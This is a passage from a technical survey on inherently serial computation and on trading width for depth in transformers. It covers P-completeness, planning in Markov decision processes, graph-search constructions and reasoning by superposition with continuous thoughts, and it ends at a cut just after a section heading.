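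In practice, the program has to guess which move is best. After a bad guess, the other processors work with a bound that is too weak and examine many positions that a serial search would have pruned. Giving up pruning is not realistic in chess, because it would multiply the work of a perfectly ordered six-level search by more than 20,000.

### Problems that seem to need a long chain

Reachability and sorting are both in NC, the class of problems that Liu and colleagues call parallel. NC lies inside P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Inherently serial problems are those outside NC, and nobody has proved that P contains any.

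The main candidates for problems in P that lie outside NC are the P-complete problems. A problem in P is P-complete if a fast parallel procedure can translate every other problem in P into it, so if one P-complete problem were in NC, all of P would be too. The standard example, which Ladner identified in 1975, is the circuit value problem, the problem of computing a circuit's output from a list of its gates, connections and inputs. Any polynomial-time program has an equivalent circuit of polynomial size, so a fast parallel way to evaluate circuits would speed up all such programs. The obvious method is to evaluate the gates in order, and in fifty years nobody has found a method that works for all circuits and takes exponentially fewer serial steps.

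P-completeness still allows smaller reductions in the number of steps. Rule 110, for example, is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1, where a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Predicting a cell many steps ahead is P-complete, but Liu and colleagues go too far when they infer that it requires simulating every step. A cell's value ten steps ahead depends on only 21 cells, so a table with 2²¹ entries, about two million, can advance the whole row ten steps at a time. Advancing it twenty steps at a time would take a table of 2.2 trillion entries. The number of steps advanced at once grows only with the logarithm of the table's size, so this method falls far short of the exponential reduction that P-completeness makes unlikely.

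### Planning with and without chance

A Markov decision process is a planning problem with a set of states, the actions available in each state, the cost of each action, and the probabilities of the states it may lead to. Solving it means finding a policy, a rule that chooses an action in every state to minimize the expected total cost. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that this problem is P-complete. They also showed that parallel algorithms can solve it very fast if every action has only one possible outcome.

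When actions have no random effects, planning is a search for the lowest-weight path, and squaring works with a small change. Each entry in the matrix holds the lowest total weight found so far for a path between two states. Each squaring tries every state as a halfway point and keeps the lowest total. The matrix needs only one number per pair of states, however many steps it covers.

When actions have random outcomes, a plan has to specify what to do after each possible outcome. Suppose an action can lead to any of 20 states, each with two actions of its own. There are 2²⁰ ways to choose the second actions, and the best choice depends on later costs. A summary of two steps may need to keep all of these alternatives, and every further step adds more. This gives an intuition for the result but doesn't prove it.

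Once a policy is fixed, no choices remain and repeated squaring works again. Tseng (1990), in *Solving H-Horizon, Stationary Markov Decision Problems in Time Proportional to Log(H)*, uses this for long-horizon plans in which later costs count for less. His algorithm works backwards from the end, updating the cost of every state in each sweep, until it finds a policy that is optimal for an infinite horizon. It then covers the remaining steps by repeated squaring, so the time grows only with the logarithm of the horizon.

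This discounting also makes P-completeness less of an obstacle. A wide machine can update all the states in a sweep at once, and if each step of delay multiplies an outcome's weight by α, every sweep multiplies the error by at most α. With α = 0.9, 44 sweeps reduce the error to below one per cent of its starting value, however many states there are. With α = 0.9999, the same reduction takes about 46,000 sweeps. But Tseng's bound on the number of sweeps needed to guarantee an exactly optimal policy grows slightly faster than the number of states.

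The favourable results assume an explicit list of every state, but puzzles and games are given as short sets of rules. A puzzle with fifty on-off switches has about 10¹⁵ states, and its matrix would have about 10³⁰ entries. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* points out that for very succinct descriptions, finding an optimal policy provably takes more than polynomial time. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997), in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, list variants ranging from highly parallelizable to requiring exponential space. Pérez and Shirmohammadi proved that even with an explicit list of states, writing a long horizon in binary can make the problem exponentially hard. Fast parallel planning is therefore realistic for a map of a thousand places, but the theorem does not extend to chess.

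### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues build on these results to propose the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, which holds that progress on many important machine learning problems, including reasoning, decision-making and modelling dynamic systems, requires more serial steps and not only more parallel computation. Part of their case comes from physics. Colliding billiard balls can in principle carry out any computation, so predicting their motion must be at least as serial as the hardest problems in P. They also prove that in certain Markov decision processes, computing even an approximately optimal policy is inherently serial, so accepting an approximate answer does not always remove the need for serial steps.

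Some of the evidence is experimental. A network with 8 layers of 256 units learned to control a simulated humanoid body better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units, although the wider network has roughly a hundred times as many weights. In the board game Hex, programs played better when a tree search expanded more positions. The Hex result is weaker evidence because expanding more positions adds total work as well as serial steps.

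Liu and colleagues' argument assumes that NC differs from P, which is unproven, and it covers only worst cases. They also acknowledge a limit for problems outside P, where they expect the exponential amount of work to matter more than the length of the chain. Sudoku, their own example, is probably one of these problems, since it is NP-complete on grids of arbitrary size. The theory describes how depth must grow as inputs get longer, so it cannot be used to determine whether 60 layers are enough for a particular puzzle.

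The argument that school math word problems are probably inherently serial is less convincing. It relies on the fact that a word problem can be drawn as a graph of arithmetic operations, which resembles the circuit value problem. But tracking whether a running count is odd or even also looks like a long chain of steps, and it parallelizes easily. If each intermediate result in a word problem feeds only one later step, the problem is an arithmetic expression. Brent's 1974 paper proved that enough processors can evaluate an expression with n terms in about 4 log₂ n steps. For 1,024 terms, that is 40 steps instead of 1,023. For eight terms, though, the bound is 12 steps and the ordinary method takes seven, so Brent's theorem offers no saving for a typical school problem.

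### When the next query depends on the last answer

A search is adaptive if the answer to one query determines the next query. Binary search is adaptive, but it can be done in fewer steps by making more comparisons at once. Ten successive comparisons could involve any of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 entries, depending on the results. Snir's method with 1,023 processors makes all of these comparisons at once and then uses the results that matter. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of steps replaced, and faster if each query has more possible answers. If each query had a hundred possible answers, replacing ten steps would take about 10¹⁸ queries.

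In a game tree, the score of the first move determines which later positions are worth examining. A wide search can examine later positions without waiting for that score, but it will waste computation on those the score would have ruled out.

Dependence between steps matters less if any two steps can be combined into one that is no harder to describe. Liu and colleagues give the example of repeatedly rearranging five objects. Each rearrangement acts on the result of the previous one, but any two in a row are equivalent to one of the 120 possible rearrangements. Combining neighboring pairs in parallel therefore reduces a sequence of 1,024 rearrangements to a single one in ten rounds.

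Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, designed a task that makes such shortcuts difficult. The input is a short program that adds and subtracts numbers in registers (small memory cells) and can skip forward depending on whether a register holds zero. The result of one instruction can therefore determine whether the next one runs. Combining two instructions into a table would mean recording their effect on every possible set of register contents. Three 8-bit registers have about 16.8 million possible sets of contents, and each additional register multiplies that number by 256.

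On this task and a maze-tracking task, transformers' accuracy fell sharply as the required chain got longer. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates its memory one token at a time, handled substantially longer chains with a single layer. Keiblinger expects similar failures in software agents, which often receive a stream of changes to files without the full files. Keiblinger also conjectures that every model that processes its whole input in parallel, as a transformer does, has a length beyond which it can no longer track changes correctly.

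Keiblinger also endorses a general argument from Zhang and colleagues (2024) that no parallel network can reproduce every step-by-step update, because each state depends on the previous one. That dependence is not enough to prove the claim, since the odd-or-even tally has it too, and a transformer can compute the tally in log₂ n layers. A proof would also have to show that the steps cannot be combined efficiently. For problems in P, a general proof that some chains cannot be shortened to a power of log n would settle whether NC differs from P.

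## Theorems on trading width for depth in transformers

Circuits in NC can get deeper as inputs get longer, but an ordinary transformer has the same number of layers for every input, so theorists can prove tighter limits on what it can compute. The theorems in this section describe what a transformer can do when only its width grows, and what it gains when its depth grows slightly too.

A typical theorem gives the number of layers, vector size, number of attention heads and precision (the number of bits in each stored number) as functions of the input length n. Precision usually grows with log n, because a model needs about log₂ n bits to tell n positions apart. Without a limit on precision, a single number could hold the entire input in its digits. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) also includes positional encoding, the way a model marks each token's place in the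 text, among the resources that matter.

Many theorems assume that the feed-forward block can compute any function of the vector at one position, however complicated. This lets theorists study attention separately. But the feed-forward block in a real transformer has a single hidden layer, so the assumption can leave many serial steps uncounted.

### A fixed number of layers

TC⁰, which lies inside NC, is the class of problems that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) extend their 2023 theorem to show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. This remains true even if the vector size or the number of tokens grows as fast as any fixed power of the input length n.

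The limit arises because a single layer contains no long chain of steps. To compute attention, each position multiplies pairs of numbers, sums at most n products and divides by a total. Threshold circuits can do this in a fixed number of gate layers when the numbers have about log n bits. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore be converted into a circuit of fixed depth, and extra width adds gates without adding depth. The theorem also requires that an algorithm with very little memory can compute the weights for each input length, which rules out storing precomputed answers in them.

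TC⁰ includes the odd-or-even question, multiplication and sorting. Two problems from the previous section probably lie outside it: deciding whether a graph has a path between two nodes, and computing the result of a long series of rearrangements of five objects. If they do, a transformer with a fixed number of layers needs a width that grows faster than any power of n to solve them. Nobody has proved that they lie outside TC⁰, because limits on threshold circuits are hard to prove.

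### Layers that grow with log n

Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can solve both problems if its number of layers grows in proportion to log n, where n is the input length. They prove this for looped transformers, which repeat one block of layers more times for longer inputs.

For paths in a graph, their construction gives a token to every pair of nodes and to every triple. The token for the triple (i, k, j) looks up whether the network has found a path from i to k and another from k to j. The token for the pair (i, j) then checks whether any of its triples succeeded. This amounts to repeated matrix squaring, with two layers for each doubling of the path length. A graph with n nodes needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers in total, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers can handle 128 nodes, and 80 layers 2.1 billion.

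The number of tokens is much less practical than the depth, which is all that Merrill and Sabharwal can fairly call "practically unbounded" at 80 layers. For n nodes, the triples need n³ padding tokens, which are empty tokens that give the network extra places to compute. A graph with 128 nodes needs about 2.1 million of them, and one with 2.1 billion nodes needs about 10²⁸.

The result on rearrangements extends to all regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize in one reading. As with rearrangements, the effects of two consecutive symbols combine into one effect that is no harder to describe, so neighbouring tokens can merge in pairs without padding. If every layer has its own weights, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, so 32 layers can process 64 symbols and 80 layers can process 262,144. Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000 because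 they leave out the rounding. The looped version takes about twice as many layers because it must determine in each round which tokens to merge.

They also show that log n tokens of chain of thought add much less than log n layers. A transformer that writes a number of tokens proportional to log n still solves only problems in TC⁰, because there are few enough possible texts for a wide circuit to test them all at once and keep the one the model would have written. There are n possible texts of log₂ n tokens if the vocabulary has two tokens, and n¹⁷ if it has 131,072. Although n¹⁷ is polynomial, it is 10⁵¹ for n = 1,000, so a circuit of polynomial width may still be far too large to build.

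Depth proportional to log n is still not enough for P-complete problems, unless NC equals P.

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary transformers to track rearrangements of five objects, using 100 million sequences. For each combination of depth and width, they recorded the furthest position at which the best model was at least 95 per cent accurate. In models with vectors of 512 numbers and between 6 and 24 layers, doubling this distance took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the theorem. Doubling the vector size added only about seven positions in models with six layers and vectors of 128 to 1,024 numbers.

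By their fitted formulas, tracking 100 rearrangements takes either 16 layers with vectors of 512 numbers or six layers with vectors of about 840,000 numbers. The 840,000 figure is a rough indication at best, because it is extrapolated a long way from only four widths. Even within the range they tested, though, adding layers was a much more efficient way to track more rearrangements than widening the vectors.

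### Packing a graph into one token

The width a transformer needs depends partly on how much information its tokens must exchange. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, compare a transformer with a group of machines that work in rounds. In each round, every machine computes on what is in its own small memory, then exchanges messages with the others. Each token corresponds to a machine, its vector to that machine's memory, and each layer to a round.

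A standard conjecture about such machines is that, if their memory grows more slowly than n, for example as n^0.99, they need a number of rounds proportional to log n to tell whether a graph is one cycle of n nodes or two cycles of n/2 nodes each. A transformer whose vector size grows that slowly would therefore need a number of layers proportional to log n for this task.

*Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) proves that two attention layers are enough if the vector size is proportional to n. In the proof, each token starts with one node's number and its row of the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each of the node's two neighbours.

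- The first attention layer leaves the tokens unchanged. The feed-forward block after it finds the neighbours' numbers, i and j, by computing i + j and i² + j², which together determine the pair.
- The same block writes the node's number and its neighbours' numbers into a vector of 3n entries, using three places reserved for that node. It fills the other places with zeros.
- The second attention layer averages all the tokens and multiplies the result by n, which turns the average into a sum. Each node used different places, so the sum is a complete list of the graph's edges.
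- The second feed-forward block reads this list and decides whether the graph is one cycle or two.

All the searching happens in the last step, and Yehudai and colleagues do not specify how the feed-forward block does it. They rely on the fact that efficient algorithms for the problem exist and that a ReLU network can simulate them. They assume that a feed-forward block can compute arbitrary functions, and add that its size in their constructions is at most polynomial in the number of nodes.

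Their result would conflict with Merrill and Sabharwal's if the final block also had a fixed depth, because the whole transformer would then be a fixed-depth network of polynomial size that solves a problem probably outside TC⁰. The number of layers inside the block must therefore grow with n, unless the problem is in TC⁰ after all. With 1,024 nodes, following the cycle in jumps that double in length takes about ten rounds, and each round needs at least one ReLU layer. A real transformer would have to spread these rounds over many of its own layers. Most of the computation would also be redundant, since after the second attention layer every token holds the same list and all 1,024 blocks solve the same problem.

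The proof shows that two layers are enough to move the information around when one vector can hold the whole graph. Yehudai and colleagues call the result unsurprising for such a sparse graph. They take it as evidence that lower bounds based on communication are brittle, since the bounds no longer apply once the vector is slightly larger.

A dense graph has too many edges to fit into a vector whose length is proportional to n. For this case, Yehudai and colleagues sketch a method that works with high probability. It compresses each row of the adjacency matrix with a random projection and uses about n log³ n numbers in total. This saves space only on large graphs. For 1,000 nodes, taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants, n log³ n is about 990,000, while the full matrix has a million entries.

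### One more hop per layer

Yehudai and colleagues also give a construction that uses its layers to search. It computes A^L, the L-th power of the graph's adjacency matrix, whose entries count the walks of length L between each pair of nodes. It needs vectors of dimension proportional to n and a number of layers proportional to L.

The construction sets the attention scores so that each node attends equally to its neighbours. Attention then averages the neighbours' vectors, which already hold the counts for shorter walks. The feed-forward block multiplies this average by the number of neighbours to recover the sum, which gives the counts for walks one step longer. A small block can do this with little serial computation. But each layer extends the walks by only one step, so checking for paths of 64 edges takes about 64 layers.

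Exact counts also need high precision. In a dense graph of 128 nodes, the number of 127-step walks between two nodes takes about 880 bits to store. Yehudai and colleagues assume precision of order log n, which is therefore enough only when L is small.

They also prove a lower bound that holds however complicated the feed-forward blocks are. The task is to detect whether any two nodes in a directed graph point at each other. If two people each know half of the possible edges, they must exchange about n² bits in the worst case to find the answer. They could do this by simulating a transformer that solves the task, exchanging n vectors for every head in every layer. The product of vector size, precision, heads and layers must therefore be at least proportional to n.

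If the vector is ten times smaller, this bound allows ten times as many layers to make up for it, so adding layers in proportion to log n would not be enough. The bound depends on the input format, because each token starts with a full row of n entries that a narrow vector cannot hold. For graphs whose nodes each have at most d edges, one layer with a vector size proportional to d log n is enough.

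Other tasks need vectors that grow faster than n. To count the copies of a pattern with k nodes, Yehudai and colleagues use a fixed number of attention layers and vectors of size n^(2−1/k). Ignoring constants, counting triangles in a graph of 1,000 nodes would take vectors of 100,000 numbers. The feed-forward blocks again do the counting, and their total computation grows exponentially with k. Under these assumptions, a vector of size n² is enough for any graph task, because it can hold every possible edge and the feed-forward block can compute the answer from them.

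### Wide against deep at 100,000 parameters

Yehudai and colleagues trained models of five shapes, each with about 100,000 parameters: 1 layer with vectors of 125 numbers, 2 layers with 89, 4 with 63, 8 with 45 and 10 with 40. The three tasks were deciding whether a graph is connected, counting its triangles and counting its four-node cycles. The graphs had 50 or 100 nodes, and each result was the average of three training runs.

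Accuracy and training loss were about the same for all five shapes, but the shallow, wide models were much faster to train and run. Yehudai and colleagues suggest that parallel hardware explains the difference in speed.

These results are good evidence that width can save time on such tasks, but weaker evidence that it can replace serial search. Counting triangles requires only local comparisons. Deciding whether a graph is connected can require following long paths, but probably didn't for many of the test graphs. In some graph families, the disconnected examples came from lowering the edge probability. A random graph made this way usually contains a node with no neighbours, which even one layer can detect from an empty row.

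A further experiment tested one-layer models with two attention heads on graphs of 50 to 400 nodes. The smallest width at which a model could fit the four-node cycle counts grew roughly in proportion to the number of nodes. This is slower than the n^1.75 growth in the theorem, which gives a sufficient width but not a necessary one.

### Depth-first search in one layer and in two

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) study a transformer that writes out a depth-first search one node at a time. The search moves from the current node to an unvisited child if there is one and otherwise returns to the node it came from. The transformer has no separate feed-forward block. Each layer applies attention and then a single ReLU, so no layer can carry out a long computation.

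The prompt lists each edge as a source token, a target token and a separator. A basic search step is to find the target of an edge leaving the current node. One attention layer is bad at this because a target token does not yet contain information about its source. Attention therefore cannot pick out the right target, and the final position has to collect information about all the targets at once.

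Ma and Sojoudi prove that this requires a "representation size" (the number of heads times the vector size times the precision) of order N² on dense graphs with N nodes. In their proof, one person encodes a string of bits in the targets of the edges, and another chooses which edge leaves the current node. The model's answer reveals the bit at that edge. A correct model must be able to reveal any of the bits, so its attention heads must carry enough information to determine all of them.

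With two layers, a representation size of order N log N is enough for the whole search. The first layer copies each token's contents into the next token, so every target token also contains its source. In the second layer, one head finds the edges that leave the current node, adds up their targets and subtracts the nodes already visited. Another head gives a lower score to the node from which the search first reached the current node, so the model steps back only when no unvisited child remains. For 1,000 nodes, ignoring constants, adding the second layer reduces the required representation size from about a million to about ten thousand.

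Ma and Sojoudi stress that representation size measures how many bits one layer of attention can deliver to a single position, not parameters or running time. The weight matrices have about N² entries in both cases, and the prompt for a dense graph has about N² tokens. The second layer therefore reduces how much information the model must bring to one position, but not the size of the whole computation.

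### Looking further ahead

Additional layers let the model check whether a child leads to the target before moving there. Ma and Sojoudi prove that k layers can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) hops when k is at least 3, which gives 2 hops for three layers and 129 for ten.

The second layer stores, with each edge, the nodes within one step of each endpoint. Every later layer except the last doubles this radius by combining stored sets, and the last layer checks which unvisited children have the target in their set. The construction uses unmasked attention, in which a token can read both earlier and later tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for graphs also uses some unmasked heads, which language models normally lack.

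The vector size stays proportional to N as the look-ahead grows, but the required precision increases. The sets are stored as counts, which multiply together at each doubling, so the number of bits is proportional to 2^(k−3) log N. With 1,000 nodes and ten layers, the proof allows for numbers of about 2,700 bits. Ma and Sojoudi's main theorem gives the precision as order log N for a fixed k, so the factor 2^(k−3) is included in the constant.

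They also warn that looking exponentially further ahead does not by itself make the search exponentially more efficient. The model checks only whether each child can reach the target within the look-ahead radius, not which child is closer. Suppose the current node has edges to v and to the target, and v also has an edge to the target. With a look-ahead of two hops, both children pass the test, so the model may visit v first.

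Ma and Sojoudi analyze the efficiency of a stronger rule that always chooses the child closest to the target if one is within range. They define efficiency as the shortest possible number of moves divided by the number the search makes. With n reachable nodes and a look-ahead of L, where n is at least L + 2, the worst-case efficiency is (L + 1)/(2n − L − 3). For 1,000 nodes, this is 0.15 per cent with a look-ahead of two hops and 7 per cent with 129. Thirteen layers would give enough look-ahead for the rule to take a shortest path every time, but they do not claim that their construction can carry out this rule.

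Their training result covers only the two-layer search. They fix the first layer and train the second layer's attention scores on written-out searches of a single graph pattern with the nodes relabelled at random. They prove that the model learns to search every graph of the same size. In an experiment with 16 nodes, the model's moves were eventually valid in all 64,325 test positions. Ma and Sojoudi also describe a 2026 proof by Huang and colleagues that a transformer with log₂ k layers can learn the parity of k bits if training removes written intermediate steps in stages. Nobody has yet proved that training finds the ten-layer look-ahead.

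### The rate of exchange

The extra width needed to replace a layer depends on what the layer does. When a layer mainly brings information together, a fairly modest increase in width can replace it. Doing a depth-first step in one layer instead of two multiplies the representation size by about N/log N, or about a hundred for 1,000 nodes. When each layer combines results from the one before, the width needed probably grows faster than any power of n. Vectors large enough to hold a whole graph avoid the problem of bringing information together, but the network still needs serial steps to search the graph.

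Because log n grows slowly, a few dozen layers are enough for large searches that allow doubling. Other resource requirements become impractical before depth does. The table uses the constructions described above to compare three ways of finding paths of up to 127 edges in a dense graph of 128 nodes.

| Construction | Layers | Tokens | Numbers per vector | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yehudai and colleagues, one hop per layer | about 126 | 128 | 384 | up to about 880 |
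| Merrill and Sabharwal, doubling with padding | 32 | about 2.1 million | fixed, whatever the graph | a multiple of log₂ of the token count |
| Ma and Sojoudi, doubling inside the vector | 10 | up to about 49,000 | about 2,400 | up to about 1,900 |

The constructions differ in input format and exact task, and none has been proven minimal. A language model with 32 layers has enough depth for both doubling methods, but it normally has neither two million spare tokens nor 1,900-bit numbers. A model could therefore run short of width or precision on such searches well before it runs short of layers.

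## Weighing many candidates at once inside a layer

The fastest constructions in the previous section need millions of spare tokens or numbers with thousands of bits. A simpler way to advance many candidates together is to assign each one a direction and add the directions of all the remaining candidates into one vector. Researchers call this superposition. To check whether a candidate is in the sum, the network takes the dot product of the sum and that candidate's direction, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products. If all the directions are at right angles to one another, the result is positive for candidates in the sum and zero for all others.

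Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, built a full graph search on this idea. After each forward pass, their two-layer transformer feeds the final layer's output vector back in as the next input instead of writing its reasoning as tokens. Hao and colleagues introduced this method, called Coconut, in 2024. The vector, known as a continuous thought, can hold many nodes at once, whereas a sampled token can name only one.

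The prompt lists the edges of a directed graph, then gives two possible destinations and a starting node. Exactly one destination is reachable from the start. As in Ma and Sojoudi's prompts, each edge ends with a marker token.

- In the first layer, each edge marker copies the source and the target of its edge into two separate parts of its own vector.
- In the second layer, attention compares the current thought with the source stored at every edge marker. The dot product is positive if the source is in the thought. Attention concentrates on those edges and adds their targets to the thought.
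- The feed-forward block checks the weight of each node separately. It sets very small weights to zero and makes all the others equal, and a final rescaling returns the vector to length 1.

### Two steps on a six-node graph

An example graph has nodes A to F and the edges A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D, C→E and F→E. The search starts at A and has to determine whether A leads to E or to F.

At the start, the thought contains only A. Its dot product with each edge's stored source is 1 for A→B and A→C and 0 for the other four edges. Attention therefore splits almost evenly between the first two, and the thought becomes roughly A + 0.5B + 0.5C. Attention never gives an edge a weight of exactly zero, so the thought also picks up small amounts of D and E. The feed-forward block removes these and evens out the rest, leaving A, B and C with a weight of 0.58 each.

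In the second step, five edges have a source in the thought, and each receives about a fifth of the attention. D gains 0.4 because two edges lead to it, and E gains 0.2. The feed-forward block then evens out the weights again, so the thought holds A, B, C, D and E at 0.45 each. The edge F→E has received almost no attention because F was never in the thought. To answer the question, the model compares the thought with the two destinations, which gives 0.45 for E and 0 for F.

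### Distance still costs steps

Zhu and colleagues prove that one set of weights makes this method work on every directed graph up to a chosen maximum size. The number of continuous thoughts must be at least the graph's diameter D, the largest number of edges on a shortest path between two nodes. One step reaches all of a node's children, even if there are 729, but it advances only one edge, so a chain of 729 edges takes 729 steps. Each step is a full pass through two layers, so the serial computation is about 2D layers long, much longer than in the constructions that double their look-ahead with every layer.

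For comparison, Zhu and colleagues cite a result in which a transformer that writes out its CoT uses a number of tokens proportional to n² for a graph of n nodes. This was the best method they knew of, and they leave open whether fewer tokens would be enough. Gu and Fu (2026), in *Emergence of Frontier Superposition*, later mistakenly cite n² as a lower bound. Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer depth-first search takes at most about 2n written moves. For a graph with 1,000 nodes and a diameter of ten, it is therefore fairer to compare ten continuous thoughts with about 2,000 written moves than with a million.

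### How many candidates fit

A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. The proof needs one for every token in the vocabulary, in each of three separate parts of the vector, so a graph with 10,000 nodes would need a vector of more than 30,000 numbers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a real network could use a smaller space if the directions were only nearly perpendicular. Far more than d such directions fit in d dimensions, and two random ones typically have a dot product of about 1/√d in magnitude, or 0.016 for d = 4,096.

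The disadvantage is that the candidates interfere with each other. Suppose the sum contains k candidates with a weight of 1 each, and the network tests for a candidate that is not among them. The result should be zero, but it is the total of k small dot products, some positive and some negative. These random errors partly cancel, so their total is typically about √(k/d). Testing for a candidate that is in the sum gives 1 plus or minus a similar error.

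With 40 candidates in a vector of 4,096 numbers, the typical error is 0.10, so a cut-off at one half almost never admits a wrong candidate. With 100 candidates the error is 0.16, and about seven of every 10,000 absent candidates pass the cut-off. With 400 candidates the error is 0.31, and about 550 of every 10,000 pass, more than the 400 genuine ones. These false candidates also cause errors in the next step, because attention follows their edges. A vector of this size can therefore carry perhaps a hundred candidates through a search of several steps. A more elaborate read-out could recover more candidates, but it would use serial steps.

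Attention also has to become more selective as more nodes are added to the sum. The vector's length stays at 1, so each of its k nodes has a weight of 1/√k, and the dot products that identify the right edges shrink accordingly. Gu and Fu find that the factor by which attention multiplies these products must grow in proportion to √k to compensate.

How quickly k grows depends on the graph. If many paths lead to the same few nodes, k stays small because it can't exceed the number of nodes. In a tree, every path leads to a different node, and k grows exponentially with distance. The puzzle tree with three moves per position has 121 nodes within four moves and 1,093 within six. By the estimate above, a vector of 4,096 numbers is about large enough for four moves. Six moves would take about 45,000 numbers for the same error rate, and twenty would take more than 200 billion. Keeping only the newest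 level of the tree would reduce these figures by only a third. Either way, doubling the width adds less than one move of depth.

### What a sum leaves out

Graph search suits superposition unusually well. The nodes one step from a set are just the combined neighbors of its members, so a layer can apply one look-up to the sum of all the candidates and get the right result for every one. Most calculations don't work this way. For example, squaring 3 and 4 separately and adding the results gives 25, but squaring their sum gives 49.

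A sum also doesn't record which properties belong together. Suppose one line of play leaves a player with a queen and one minute on the clock, and another leaves the player with a rook and two minutes. Adding up the four properties gives the same vector as a queen with two minutes and a rook with one. The network could reserve a direction for each combination, but ten properties with ten possible values each have ten billion combinations. Superposition can therefore track a set of nodes whose properties are stored elsewhere, as the edges are in the prompt, but it can't give each hypothesis its own working memory, which a search needs if it has to construct each new position from the last.

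The route to a node is also lost. In the six-node graph, the final thought contains D but does not show whether the search came through B or C. The sum holds a weight for each candidate, which a network could use as a score. But attention adds incoming scores, while a planner usually needs the best one. This addition is why D came out twice as strong as E before the feed-forward block evened them out.

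A transformer can avoid some of these problems by using separate token positions, each with its own vector. In 2024, Brinkmann and colleagues reported that a small transformer trained to find paths in trees works backwards from the goal, running several chains in parallel at different positions. The same year, Saparov and colleagues found that small transformers trained on graph search store the set of nodes reachable from each node at that node's position, and merge these sets from layer to layer. This method is close to Ma and Sojoudi's doubling construction, though the sets still have to fit into vectors.

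### What small models learn

To find out whether training produces the breadth-first search in their proof, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model with vectors of 768 numbers. The questions came from ProsQA, a set of artificial puzzles about chains of invented categories, and had solutions three or four edges long. In stage i of training, the model produced i continuous thoughts and then had to name the i-th node on the correct path.

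The model reached nearly perfect accuracy. A model of the same size that wrote out the path as tokens solved about 75 per cent of the puzzles, and a 12-layer version solved 83 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to written reasoning because the training examples showed only correct paths, so the models that wrote out paths had to choose the right branch every time and had no practice in backtracking.

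The model's attention scores partly match the proof. In the first step, edges whose source the search had already reached got an average score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for the rest. By the fourth step, those averages were 0.29 and 0.12, while edges on the correct path got 2.23. The trained model thus starts with a broad search and increasingly favours the correct path. Training it to name random nodes at the right distance, instead of nodes on the correct path, led to a similar preference, which Zhu and colleagues do not explain.

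Why would a model keep several candidates if its examples show only one path? Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, trace this to a single quantity, μ, which measures how strongly a thought attends to edges that start from its own nodes. Raising μ helps the model to tell reachable nodes from unreachable ones, but it also favours nodes with many incoming edges. In a simplified model, training changes μ at a rate proportional to

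d* − F(μ)

Here d* is the number of edges from the current set to the correct next node. F(μ) is the average of this count over all nodes, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

In the six-node graph, suppose the thought holds A, B and C and the correct next node is E. E has one incoming edge, so d* is 1, while D has two. At μ = 0, F is 0.79, so μ rises. It stops at about 0.89, where F reaches 1, because any further increase would shift too much probability to D. The model then gives D a probability of 21 per cent, E 13 per cent and the unreachable node F 8 per cent, so D and E both remain candidates. If the correct node always had the most incoming edges, μ would grow without limit.

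This analysis covers only the second layer and replaces the usual attention formula with a linear one. A full two-layer model behaved much as the analysis predicts. The difference in attention scores between frontier edges and other edges rose to about 60 and then levelled off, and the model answered 96.2 per cent of the test questions correctly. It could also extend the search to a third and fourth thought before training had required more than two.

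Both experiments rewarded the model for intermediate steps. Gu and Fu tested the effect of removing this help, using a model that searches one step further in each layer of a single pass. They trained it on random graphs of 50 nodes with vectors of 64 numbers, and measured how closely its final vector matched an equally weighted sum of the correct nodes, where 1 is a perfect match. After three steps, the match was about 0.7 when the model was trained with a target at every layer, but about 0.35 when the only target was at the end. With only the final target, the later steps barely improved on their starting point.

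According to Gu and Fu's analysis, the training signal from the final answer shrinks by a factor of √b at each layer it passes back through, where b is the average number of outgoing edges per node. For b = 4 and ten layers, the signal reaching the first layer would be about 256 times weaker than one from a direct target. Gu and Fu conclude that end-to-end training provably cannot find the search. That is too strong, because some signal still reaches the early layers and they trained for only 400 passes through the data. But their result suggests that a language model is unlikely to learn a long search of this kind from final answers alone.

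In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) examined the role of width by training models on a version of ProsQA with 40 tokens. They made the models deeper and narrower while holding the total size at about 15 million parameters.

| Layers | Numbers per vector | Accuracy with continuous thoughts | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% | 30.9% |
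| 4 | 544 | 91.8% | 39.7% |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6% | 73.2% |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4% | 70.0% |

The wide models depended on their thoughts, but the deepest one hardly used them. Extra depth alone did little harm, since a 12-layer model with the full width of 768 still reached 91.2 per cent. At widths of 64 and below, no model with up to 12 layers exceeded 68.3 per cent.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe this as a width bottleneck, but lack of space can explain only part of it. For 40 tokens, the three parts of the vector in the 2025 proof would need 120 dimensions, plus some for positions. A vector with 64 dimensions is too short for that, but 320 should be ample, so the narrow 12-layer model probably failed for some other reason. None of these experiments comes near the interference limit, because the vector in every successful model had more dimensions than there were nodes.

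### Pretrained models follow one candidate

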